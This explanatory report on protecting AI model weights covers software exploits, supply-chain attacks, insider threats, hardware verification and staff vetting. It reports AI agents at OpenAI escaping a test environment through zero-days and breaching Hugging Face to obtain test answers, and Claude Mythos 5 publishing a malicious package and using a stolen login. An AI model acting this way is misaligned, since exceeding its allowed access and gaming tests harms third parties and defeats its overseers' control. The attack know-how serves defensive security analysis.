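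The mass break-ins many people feared did not follow. By October 26, sensors run by a Dutch research group had logged more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The confirmed successes were 35 break-ins on a researcher's decoy servers, whose setup favoured the attacker. Whittaker credits the secrecy before the release, which largely held, the difficulty of exploiting the flaws, and luck. Trail of Bits had an unreleased exploit that, according to its chief executive, worked against standard configurations.

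Repairs were still under way a month later. On November 19, Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported seven more critical fixes, one of them needed because an October patch had been incomplete. Four days later, his *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (2026) described another flaw that reopened the October line of attack. Many servers will never get these patches. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive updates. Greig also cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of vulnerable systems may stay unpatched.

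Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, notes that security specialists were still debating in December whether the alarm had been justified. The number of websites broken into is the wrong measure of the risk to weights, because a thief needs only one exploit that works against one company, and would rather nobody else used it. An AI developer has little reason to run PHP on the servers that hold its weights, and it can update its own machines within hours. But it still depends on other people's software, and updating quickly would not have helped during the ten weeks when no patch existed.

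### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models at OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could exploit software flaws, and had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. The models worked as agents, meaning they could run programs and take many steps without supervision.

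OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the test environment as cut off from the internet, except that agents could fetch software packages through an internal service. In May, agents discovered they could leave each other notes on this service. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. A week later the service crashed, and OpenAI found that agents had used a previously unknown flaw to make themselves administrators of the service. OpenAI blocked the flaw and restarted the tests on July 7.

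The next day, agents began using another unknown flaw in the same service to reach the internet. They were looking for answers to the test, parts of which may have been impossible, since no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. They worked out that Hugging Face might have the solutions, and one agent found the logins of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. On July 11, agents uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers disclose confidential data, including more logins, when they processed it. The agents then found a way to run commands on those servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling a single process to holding administrator rights across several groups of machines.

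Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from that weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16, without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to one of its models on July 20, a day after an alert about its own systems. Agents there had used a publicly known but unpatched operating system flaw to take over a machine in the research environment, and had then moved on to other machines.

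The agents were after test answers and did not steal frontier weights. They took logins, a limited amount of internal data and four private collections of code. But they used nearly every method described above: zero-days, a published flaw, exposed logins and step-by-step widening of access. They did some of this inside a frontier developer's research environment, the kind of place where staff work with unreleased models.

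OpenAI concluded that companies should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. It expects criminals and states to use groups of agents deliberately, and it wants defenders to have several overlapping but independent controls. Epoch AI counted at least three previously unknown flaws in the attack and argued that the models' ability should have surprised nobody, since several independent tests had already pointed to it. Hugging Face's chief executive, quoted in OpenAI's first statement on the incident (OpenAI, 2026), said AI safety needs "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

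### Who gains from cheap discovery

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage eventually. They cite the precedent of fuzzing, in which a computer feeds a program millions of random inputs and checks for crashes. Fuzzing is now a routine way to make software safer, though it also helped attackers, and some people had feared it would mainly help them. A developer can search its own code before attackers can, because they have to wait for its release. Anthropic followed this reasoning when it first gave Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source maintainers, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI thinks restricted access had done more good than harm by July, citing a large rise in the number of serious flaws that vendors had disclosed and patched.

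AI developers are well placed to benefit because they have the strongest models before anyone else, and the machines that hold weights are a small part of their business. If attackers and defenders use similar models, they may find many of the same flaws, as four separate teams did with PHP. A state's stockpile of zero-days would then lose its value faster than it used to. This is the best reply to sceptics who expect states always to know of flaws that nobody else does, although it applies only to flaws that today's models can find.

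The slow pace of repairs gives less reason for hope. When Carlini and colleagues published their results, over 99% of the flaws they had found were still unpatched, partly because people had to check each serious report before sending it on. Human experts gave exactly the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reviewed reports, so the checks were mostly a formality. But somebody still has to write each fix, and many of those who do are volunteers or work for small non-profits. *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (Barron, 2026) describes an influx of AI-assisted reports to PHP's maintainers even before the October flaws became public. Whittaker adds that the number of contributors has stayed about the same while the reports have multiplied.

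Restrictions on the strongest models also help for only a limited time. Epoch AI cites estimates that put the hacking ability of GLM 5.2, a model anyone can download, between that of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four to seven months earlier. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, downloadable models would catch up with it between August and November 2026. Epoch AI cautions that Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol were such large jumps that the old lag may not be a good guide. Once a model this capable can be downloaded, a criminal group can use it without these restrictions.

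Until then, the restrictions also apply to many defenders. The software developer Simon Willison thinks the Hugging Face incident is the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Hugging Face had to use its own open models to investigate an attack by OpenAI's best models, and OpenAI admitted the company to its programme for trusted defenders only afterwards. This objection is serious for the suppliers that AI companies rely on, but it matters less for the AI companies themselves because they already have the models.

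Having the tools did not protect OpenAI in July, though. Its models could find zero-days in the package service, but it learned of those zero-days because its own agents were exploiting them. It did not report using its models to search its critical infrastructure for flaws until after the incident. A developer can realistically close flaws in time in its own code and the few programs it keeps near its weights, if it searches them first and repeats the search whenever something changes. This is much less realistic for the rest of the company's network, where most intruders begin.

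### What the standard defences leave open

One answer is to run less code on the servers that hold weights. A server that does nothing else needs no email program, web browser or general package service, and a flaw in software that is not installed cannot let anyone in. People who want SL5 rely heavily on this approach. The server still needs some programs, including the operating system and the software that runs the model. A shared machine also needs software that separates one customer's programs from another's. Mythos Preview found a flaw in one such product, which was written in a language designed to prevent that type of mistake, but the model could not turn the flaw into a working exploit.

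Companies also add layers of defence, which help most when they have no weakness in common. If three layers each stop nine attempts in ten and fail independently, one attempt in a thousand gets through. But if all three depend on the same service, a flaw in that service can defeat them together, letting one attempt in ten through. OpenAI's test environment had this problem. Its network controls blocked the agents from reaching the internet directly, but the package service had its own connection, and many of the test programs shared one login to that service.

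OpenAI has since removed that service from the environment, put each agent's workspace inside a more strongly isolated virtual machine, and begun work on automated attacks against its own defences. At first it also blocked all outgoing connections. It acknowledged that the stricter controls slowed its research, which is the objection developers raise when they resist such measures. Layers of defence also give a company time to notice an intruder, but somebody has to act on the warning. The alert of June 27 came eleven days before the agents used the second flaw.

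The strongest common defence against attackers who trick employees is a hardware login key, a small device that the employee plugs in or taps. The key answers a mathematical challenge from the website, and its answer is valid only for that site's true address. An employee who falls for a fake page gives away nothing that works on the real one. This blocks the most common form of a trick that RAND estimated even amateurs had about a 50% chance of pulling off.

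A key protects only the login itself, so an intruder who controls the employee's laptop can wait until the employee has logged in and then copy the token that keeps the session open. A caller may also persuade the company's help desk to register a new key. Keys don't help when one program logs in to another, because nobody is there to tap a device, and the agents in July relied largely on the tokens that programs use for such logins.

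Companies can limit the damage by making each token expire quickly and allow only one task. That fails if the intruder reaches the signing key, the secret a system uses to make its tokens. On July 19, agents in a separate OpenAI test found a signing key that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage, and used it to make themselves administrators again. Cancelling their tokens would not have kept them out, because they could have made new ones until OpenAI replaced the key.

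## Can suppliers and their code be trusted?

A frontier developer writes only part of the software it runs and makes very little of its own equipment. An attacker who alters a supplier's product before it reaches the developer doesn't have to break in, because the developer installs the product itself. Security specialists call this a supply-chain compromise. An attacker can also steal from a vendor that already holds the developer's information or has access to its systems.

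### Three routes through other companies

Programmers build on packages, which are ready-made pieces of code for common jobs. Most packages come from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, where almost anyone can publish. A package usually depends on other packages that its users may never have heard of. Code generally runs with the permissions of whoever installed it, so a malicious package on an engineer's laptop can read whatever the engineer can.

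Developers also buy equipment and services, including chips, network gear and firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a device. In a rented data centre, the cloud provider's staff and software control the machines that run the developer's programs. Builders can also be a security risk. In 1985 the United States halted work on its new embassy in Moscow after finding that the Soviet side had built listening devices into the structure.

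Other vendors test models before release, give legal advice, or recruit people to rate a model's answers. An attacker who targets these vendors may find a login, a description of the developer's systems, or an employee to recruit.

RAND scored the three routes in 2024 as follows:

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code built into the developer's software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
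| Equipment and services it buys | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Vendors that hold its information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A crime syndicate would therefore have a 60–80% chance of getting closer to the weights through an altered package or product, but only a 20–40% chance through a vendor's information. The vendor route probably scores lower because that information more often gives an attacker clues than access. These scores assume basic defences. A frontier developer has stronger ones, but they may help less here than against other attacks, because the attacker starts by breaching the supplier.

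### Why one compromise reaches many companies

The best-known example is SolarWinds, a US company whose software monitors networks. In 2020 Russian intelligence altered the software while it was being built, and about 18,000 customers installed the altered updates. Of these, the attackers broke further into about 100 companies and nine US agencies. The updates circulated for about nine months before anyone noticed.

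Checks designed to stop strangers did not help those customers, because the update came from a company they trusted, through the usual channel, with that company's digital signature. The attackers also got wide access to the customers' systems, because monitoring software needs it to work.

The risk grows with the number of suppliers. Suppose a developer's systems use 1,000 packages, and each has a one in a thousand chance of turning malicious in a given year. If these events are independent, the chance that at least one package turns malicious that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

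### The two attacks on LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source tool that lets a program use many companies' models through one interface, so it often handles the logins for all of them. Attackers published malicious versions of it twice in 2026.

The March attack began with Trivy, a program that scans code for security flaws. LiteLLM ran Trivy automatically, in an environment that also held the logins for publishing new releases. LiteLLM had not specified which version of Trivy to use, and an altered version apparently copied the logins, according to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). The attackers then published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which were available for about 40 minutes. These may have exposed logins from more than 2,500 organisations, according to *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

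LiteLLM responded by cancelling the exposed logins, separating the stages of its release process and starting work on signed releases. The second attack bypassed these measures. In May, LiteLLM had accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. It soon removed the file but did not cancel the key. According to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), an intruder used the key to reach the tool on October 10 and found a token there that gave control of all LiteLLM's code repositories. The intruder collected more tokens over the next eleven days and published a malicious version on October 21.

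A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the intruder had two engineers' tokens. Wang notes that the first stolen token would have let the intruder remove the rule anyway. The Frontier Model Forum recommends joint approval for critical operations, but the LiteLLM attack shows that joint approval is much weaker if someone with a copy of a person's token can approve in their name.

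LiteLLM noticed the malicious release after a little over an hour. The release was on PyPI for about two hours, and users downloaded it about 49,000 times, as Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. The malicious code ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing which AI models could be accessed with stolen Amazon cloud logins. Criminals use such logins to run models at the victim's expense.

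Neither attack is known to have exposed a frontier model's weights, and by late October no organisation had publicly confirmed a break-in through the second. The attackers seem to have wanted free use of models, but that is only mildly reassuring, because a stolen cloud login could also open the storage where a company keeps its own weights if the account has permission to read them.

### The worm that reached OpenAI

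On May 11, 2026, security researchers discovered an attack they called Mini Shai-Hulud. It used a worm, a program that spreads itself, to steal tokens from the systems that build packages and to publish infected versions of packages. In six minutes the attackers released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a project that makes tools for building websites, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The wider attack hit more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, one of them from the French AI company Mistral. LiteLLM escaped this time because it sends requests to Mistral directly instead of using Mistral's package.

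The worm infected two OpenAI employees' devices. The attackers then reached some of the company's internal code repositories and took a limited number of logins, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). Those repositories also held the certificates that prove an OpenAI app is genuine. An attacker could use them to try to pass off a malicious program as OpenAI's own, and so target people who trust OpenAI as a supplier. The company replaced the certificates and required Mac users to update their apps. It found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates or reached its production systems or intellectual property, which would include the weights.

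After an earlier supply-chain incident, OpenAI had begun introducing new settings in stages. These would have blocked the infected package, but the two devices did not have them yet.

The effects of such an attack can last long after the malicious packages are gone. In September, the security company CrowdSec disclosed that someone had used a token linked to the TanStack attack to copy about 170 of its private repositories through a former employee's account (The Hacker News, *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub*, 2026).

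### From a vendor to a restricted model

Mercor recruits people to give feedback on AI models. It confirmed a security incident tied to the March versions of LiteLLM but declined to say whether anyone had taken customer or contractor data, TechInformed reports. The criminal group Lapsus$ put up for auction what it said were four terabytes of Mercor's data, according to BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise*.

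Information from Mercor then seems to have helped a small group of unauthorised people reach Anthropic's Claude Mythos while access was restricted. Tom's Hardware reports that a worker gave colleagues access to the model. The group guessed the model's online location from what the Mercor hack had revealed about Anthropic's file systems and its names for earlier models. They reportedly asked it only for simple things, such as websites, to avoid Anthropic's notice.

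These people could use the model but did not obtain its weights. If the reports are right, though, a chain of events that began with a security scanner led through LiteLLM and Mercor to one of Anthropic's most closely held models. Even a developer that vetted Mercor carefully would have had little reason to examine a scanner used by one of Mercor's software suppliers. RAND's low scores for vendors may therefore be too low for attackers who can combine a vendor's information with someone else's access.

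### A malicious package made by an AI model

In 2026 an AI model also carried out a supply-chain attack on its own. Anthropic disclosed the incident in July and published a fuller assessment in September. An outside partner had built a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

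Claude Mythos 5 registered a PyPI account with a disposable email address and published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it. Anthropic found that one of them leaked a login, which the model used to enter a real security vendor's database. The package was reportedly available for about an hour, according to the AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos 5*. No weights were stolen in the incident.

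The model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, but Anthropic concluded that it had disregarded considerable evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic recreated a similar situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models in about 30%. Anthropic thinks the safeguards on its released Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the attack, but the partner was testing Mythos 5 without such safeguards. Anthropic has since set requirements for partners that test unreleased models in this way.

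RAND gave amateurs at most a 20% chance of getting closer to a company's weights through the software packages it uses. That estimate now looks doubtful for an amateur with an unrestricted model of this ability, because the model did every step itself, including finding a use for the stolen login. Reaching a particular AI developer would still be harder than reaching 15 systems that happened to install a new package.

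### What checks on software can catch

A software inventory lists every component and version a company uses. It lets the company find out quickly whether it has installed a release that turns out to be malicious, though it cannot stop an attack.

Pinning is more protective. The company specifies the exact version of each package and checks the file against a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends pinning all outside code used in training. In March, people who ran LiteLLM from its official bundle were not affected because the bundle's contents were pinned, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

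A company can also refuse any package version released less than, say, a day ago. OpenAI's new controls include a minimum age, and a one-day wait would have kept out all the malicious LiteLLM versions. Waiting is riskier when the new version fixes a flaw, because attackers can study the fix in the meantime, as they could with PHP. The company could make exceptions for urgent fixes, but an attacker could describe a malicious release as an urgent fix.

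A digital signature shows that a release came from someone with the supplier's key and that nobody has changed it since, but the release may have been malicious from the start. LiteLLM said that its own release system had "built, signed and published" the malicious October version. TanStack's infected packages also came from its legitimate release system, which the attackers' code had taken over during a build, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm*. According to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the same campaign produced ten malicious versions of another package in August, all with valid records of where they came from.

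Reproducible builds can reveal some tampering that signature checks miss. Several parties independently turn the same source code into a finished program and compare the results, which should be identical. A difference suggests that someone tampered with one of the builds. This could have exposed the TanStack packages if somebody had compared builds before installing them. It does not help if the malicious lines are in the source code itself, because somebody then has to read the code to find them. AI models now make reading code much less work, but the attacker can use the same models to test how well the lines are hidden.

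All of these checks work better against criminals than against a patient state. Criminals who want thousands of logins have to infect many machines quickly, and somebody soon notices. A state that wants one developer's weights could write code that does nothing on anyone else's machines. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in xz, a compression tool used across Linux systems, after noticing that logins took half a second too long. Whoever planted it had spent about two years earning the maintainer's trust. States do attack through open-source packages. Amazon links a North Korean group to the recent surge in poisoned ones, according to *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026).

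Buying from several suppliers helps only if the attacker has to compromise all of them. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each supplier, independently of the others. If traffic must pass through firewalls from two makers in turn, the attacker has a 1% chance of getting through both. If a company instead splits its servers between two makers, and compromising either would lead to the weights, the attacker's chance rises from 10% to 19%.

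### Why hardware is harder

A company can read source code, rebuild it and compare the results, but can do very little of this with a chip. A modern accelerator has at least tens of billions of transistors, and the buyer does not get the full design. Few companies design these chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. Two competing accelerators may therefore come from the same factories, which limits the benefit of buying both.

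Besides accelerators, a server contains network cards, storage drives and a controller that lets staff restart the machine remotely. Each has its own processor, with firmware that the maker usually keeps secret. Firmware runs beneath the operating system, so ordinary security software may not detect what it does, and malicious firmware can remain after the company wipes the machine.

Engineers can inspect a chip by removing it layer by layer and photographing each layer under an electron microscope. This destroys the chip, so a buyer can check only a sample. If someone altered the design, every chip has the change, and an inspector who has the true design might find it by examining one chip. But an attacker might instead alter only a few units on their way to the buyer, which a sample could miss. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe the US National Security Agency altering network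 equipment on its way to the agency's targets.

Sampling is a poor way to detect that kind of tampering. If 10 chips in an order of 10,000 are bad, an inspector who destroys 100 at random has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, the inspector would have to destroy about 2,600 chips. A few altered accelerators would not be enough to steal a whole model, because the weights are spread over many chips and the thief would still have to get them out of the building. An altered network card or controller could be more useful to a thief as a first foothold.

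Replacing hardware is also slow. The SL5 Task Force warns that a new chip takes years, whereas LiteLLM published a clean version six days after the March attack.

### Can a private company verify its chips?

At SL5, RAND asks for software and hardware that the developer makes itself or obtains from an extremely reliable source. A developer could plausibly write the few programs that run beside its weights, especially now that AI models write much of the code. Making its own chips would be harder, since even Google, which designs accelerators, depends on outside factories to produce them. In practice, meeting the hardware requirement depends on finding a supplier and having some way to tell that it is reliable.

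Developers who match security to risk would review their important suppliers and mostly trust established chipmakers. A chipmaker would lose a great deal if customers found a hidden way into its products, and criminals have much easier ways to steal weights. This approach gives reasonable protection against a criminal syndicate but less against a state, which could recruit one engineer or alter one shipment without the chipmaker's knowledge.

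People who want to start years ahead think a developer can get trustworthy chips by choosing suppliers early, putting its requirements into the design and inspecting what arrives. Not all of them think it can do this alone. Nevo's plan relies on US agencies for anti-tampering technology, which suggests that private companies do not yet have the tools they need.

Sceptics expect a state to find a supplier that nobody has checked. Developers compete for scarce AI chips, which gives some support to jbash's prediction that no company would accept RAND's supply-chain rules. A developer that needs every chip it can get is in a weak position to reject a shipment or insist on seeing the design.

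A private company can probably verify that its chips came from the expected manufacturer, because many modern chips contain secret keys that can prove their origin. But a chip altered at the factory could still pass that test. To rule out such tampering, the company would need access to the chip's design and the production line. A very large customer might negotiate for that access, but only a government could demand it.

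## Can people with access be trusted?

A developer that could check every chip and package would still have to let people work on its models. Some of these people can access the weights as part of their job, and others run the systems that protect the weights. Nevo and colleagues report that the experts they consulted increasingly agree that insiders are a significant danger.

RAND's scale requires protection against insiders only from SL3 upwards, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly rated at or just below SL3, so it is unclear whether either company meets the requirement.

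### Five human routes

RAND lists five ways of getting closer to the weights through people:

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Pressure on the organisation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Access the organisation approves | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Bribery covers any willing help, whether the motive is money, a grudge or a cause. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, said he did it for the money. Ana Montes, a US intelligence analyst, spied for Cuba because she opposed US policy in Central America. RAND notes that recruiters don't have to reveal who they work for. A foreign agency can pose as a business partner or a campaign group, depending on the target. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might believe they were helping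 people who want to slow it down. Even an employee who reports the approach can't tell the company who was really behind it.

Extortionists threaten the employee or someone close to them. Recruiters can also create their own leverage by persuading an employee to copy one file that seems harmless, then threatening to expose the employee unless they provide more.

The scores for bribery and extortion rise from 1 for a lone professional to 4 for a crime syndicate. That seems too steep for extortion, since RAND notes that even minor criminals can find out where someone lives and threaten to stab them. The scores also account for whether an attacker would be willing to take the risk, which may explain part of the increase. OC3, the category for crime syndicates, also includes disgruntled employees, who don't need to be bribed or threatened.

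An agency places a candidate by training someone to win a job at the company. This is slow and expensive, but the agency may be able to use people it trained long before it chose the target, because employers in a field tend to look for similar qualifications. Marcus Klingberg became deputy head of Israel's biological research institute and passed information about its weapons research to the Soviet Union. This route scores 1 for every attacker up to OC3, so stopping a planted engineer is not by itself a requirement for SL3.

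The last two routes work through the company's own decisions. An investor could gain influence over a developer, then press it into a partnership that gives another institution access. Or the company's leaders could grant access knowingly, perhaps for payment. RAND's example of approved access is Carnivore, a tool the FBI used to monitor internet traffic under court authorisation. Checking employees doesn't block these routes, because the employees involved are following instructions. RAND recommends vetting investors from SL4 upwards. It also warns that its analysis understates the danger in countries whose intelligence services use state power against organisations at home.

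### How an insider shortens the chain

A researcher who works directly with the weights already has access to them and to the company's systems, and may also be able to read the weights unencrypted. If a theft takes four steps that each independently work 60% of the time, an outsider succeeds 13% of the time, but an insider who can skip two of them succeeds 36% of the time. An intruder with a stolen employee login has some of the same advantage until the company cancels the login.

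An insider also knows things an outsider would have to discover, such as where old copies are and which alerts people ignore. An insider usually lacks the skill and equipment to move terabytes unnoticed, but a state can supply both. It can also have the insider do something small, such as describing the network or connecting a device, while its own specialists do the rest.

### Threats to relatives abroad

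Companies usually look for insider threats by watching for signs such as debts, sudden wealth, grievances or odd working hours. An employee whose family is under threat may show none of these signs. Russia has been accused of forcing Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families, and RAND also cites reports that China coerces exiles around the world on a larger scale than any other country.

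An employer in San Francisco cannot see when a security officer visits an engineer's parents in another country. The engineer may have been loyal when hired and may still be, so even a thorough interview during hiring would have found nothing. The engineer also has good reason to stay silent, because telling the company could mean losing their access and putting their parents in more danger. At SL5, RAND calls for protecting executives and people who handle sensitive material, but a company's bodyguards could do little for relatives who live under the government making the threat.

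An employer can at least make it safer for an employee to report threats from a state, for example by promising that they will keep their job. This works only if the employee trusts the company more than they fear the state.

### Linwei Ding and Google's trade secrets

Two US criminal cases give the best public view of insiders at leading AI companies. Neither is known to involve model weights.

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. According to the indictment, he began copying confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. He pasted the contents into notes on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs before uploading them, which helped him avoid detection. He copied more than a thousand files, which described Google's AI chips and the software that makes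 thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

While still at Google, Ding discussed a senior job with one Chinese technology company and founded another. Prosecutors said a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so he would appear to be at work while he was in China. Google questioned him in December 2023, after it noticed him uploading more files from China. He said he had saved them as evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. He resigned soon afterwards. Google then learned that he had presented his company to investors in Beijing, and federal agents arrested him in March 2024.

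In January 2026 a jury found former Google engineer Ding guilty of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. On August 20 the trial judge threw out part of the conviction, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. He overturned all seven espionage counts but upheld the theft verdict, according to The Epoch Times' *前Google工程师窃取AI机密案 法院撤销7项罪* (2026). The evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, in words quoted by Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but did not prove that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. Ding is appealing his conviction, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer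 Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

If an effort as feeble as the judge described could go on for about a year at a company with Google's resources, a trained spy might do much better. But Ding's files were small. Even at ten megabytes each, a thousand files would take up ten gigabytes, a hundredth of the size of a one-terabyte model. His success is therefore better evidence of the danger to know-how than of the danger to weights.

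The ruling also shows how hard it is to tell whom an insider is working for. Prosecutors had search warrants and years to investigate and still could not prove a link to a government. An employer deciding whether to suspend someone doesn't have to meet the high standard of proof of a criminal court, but has far less evidence.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the conference room at OpenAI

The second case is still before the courts, and the accused is presumed innocent. The criminal complaint, summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), concerns Alfozan, an engineer from Saudi Arabia who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. On September 30, 2026, staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a conference room where executives often discussed unpublished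 research, product plans and dealings with governments. The recorder's contents were encrypted. OpenAI worked out that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, although he had no authority to enter it or attend meetings there.

Investigators allegedly found a second recorder on October 5, in an unattended bag. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Alfozan had a ticket to Saudi Arabia for October 12, three days after his arrest. He is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. OpenAI said nobody had taken weights, source code or customer data, and that it had used its own models to study the device and identify who planted it.

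Prosecutors made broader allegations in later filings. They say a member of the Saudi royal family was in frequent contact with Alfozan over WhatsApp and was recruiting him for a job on a planned AI project in Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that they also allege a Saudi military official bought the tickets on which Alfozan's wife and infant son left the United States. Prosecutors also accuse Alfozan of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential ones, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026).

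A magistrate judge ordered Alfozan held in October as a flight risk, but on November 24 allowed his release on a $1 million bond. His lawyers said in a motion, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was complete.

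OpenAI found the recorder within days, whereas Google took more than a year to notice Ding's copying. But the recorder was a physical object that could be found, and cameras had filmed the corridor. A photograph of a screen leaves no trace on the company's network. The messages that prosecutors consider suspicious were on WhatsApp, which an employer normally has no right to read. Both cases became public only because the company noticed something, so they can't show how many insiders go undetected.

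### How many people need access

RAND's experts disagreed about whether developers must cut the number of people authorised to access the weights to the low tens. Suppose 300 people can each copy the weights, and each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of helping a thief in a given year. The chance that at least one of them helps is then 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or 26%. Cutting the number to 30 would lower it to 3%.

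A state could respond by concentrating on the 30. If its extra effort raised the chance for each of them to one in 100, the total would return to 26%. The cut should still help if the company uses it to vet, monitor and protect people better, which is much easier with a smaller group. Without that extra protection, the cut may only leave the state with fewer people to target.

The disagreement depends partly on what counts as access, since few researchers who experiment on a model need to copy it. From SL3 upwards, RAND wants even authorised staff to reach the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy. This software should allow only simple operations and contain as little outside code as possible.

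Some research is hard to fit into such a system. People who study how a model works internally need to examine the numbers inside it, and engineers need to find out why a training run failed. The draft SL5 standard's *Security Architecture Overview* also warns of attacks that get data out by combining several permitted operations. Limiting each request is therefore not enough if a researcher can make thousands. The software's administrators may also be able to change the rules, which makes them more valuable than most researchers to someone recruiting insiders.

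### Requiring two people

RAND also recommends requiring more than one person to approve sensitive operations. In the example above, if copying the weights required any two of the 300 people to act together, the chance that at least two would be willing is about 4%, nearly as low as if access were cut to 30 people. Doing both would reduce it to about 0.04%. This makes joint approval attractive to a developer that does not want to shut out most of its researchers.

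These figures assume that a thief needs two corrupt employees, but one may be enough if an honest colleague approves a request without checking it. A corrupt engineer could describe a copy as a routine backup, and a busy colleague who approves 20 backups a week might not ask questions. An insider might also obtain a colleague's token, as the intruder did at LiteLLM. Joint approval works best when requests are rare and the second person understands them well enough to know when to refuse.

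The draft SL5 standard requires two people to authorise critical operations on the models it protects. In rooms where staff can access those models, nobody may work alone, and only people in the highest vetting tier may enter without an escort.

The same standard treats a misaligned or compromised AI model as a distinct kind of insider, because it might sabotage research or copy itself out. Martin and Mercer argue in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* that some ideas from personnel security carry over to AI despite the profound differences between models and people. A model can't be coerced through threats to its relatives, but it also has no past employer who could give a reference. Joint approval would also be much weaker if both approvers were copies of one model, since they would probably have the same faults.

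### Vetting in five tiers

The draft standard sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to their access to protected models and critical infrastructure. The checks become stricter at each level:

| | Lowest tier (SenL-1) | Highest tier (SenL-5) |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Baseline checks | Verified interviews with the person and their references |
| Repeat screening | Every 18 months | Every 13 months |
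| Monitoring | Periodic checks | Intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems |
| Obligations | Standard confidentiality agreement | Special rules for handling the models, and restrictions after leaving |

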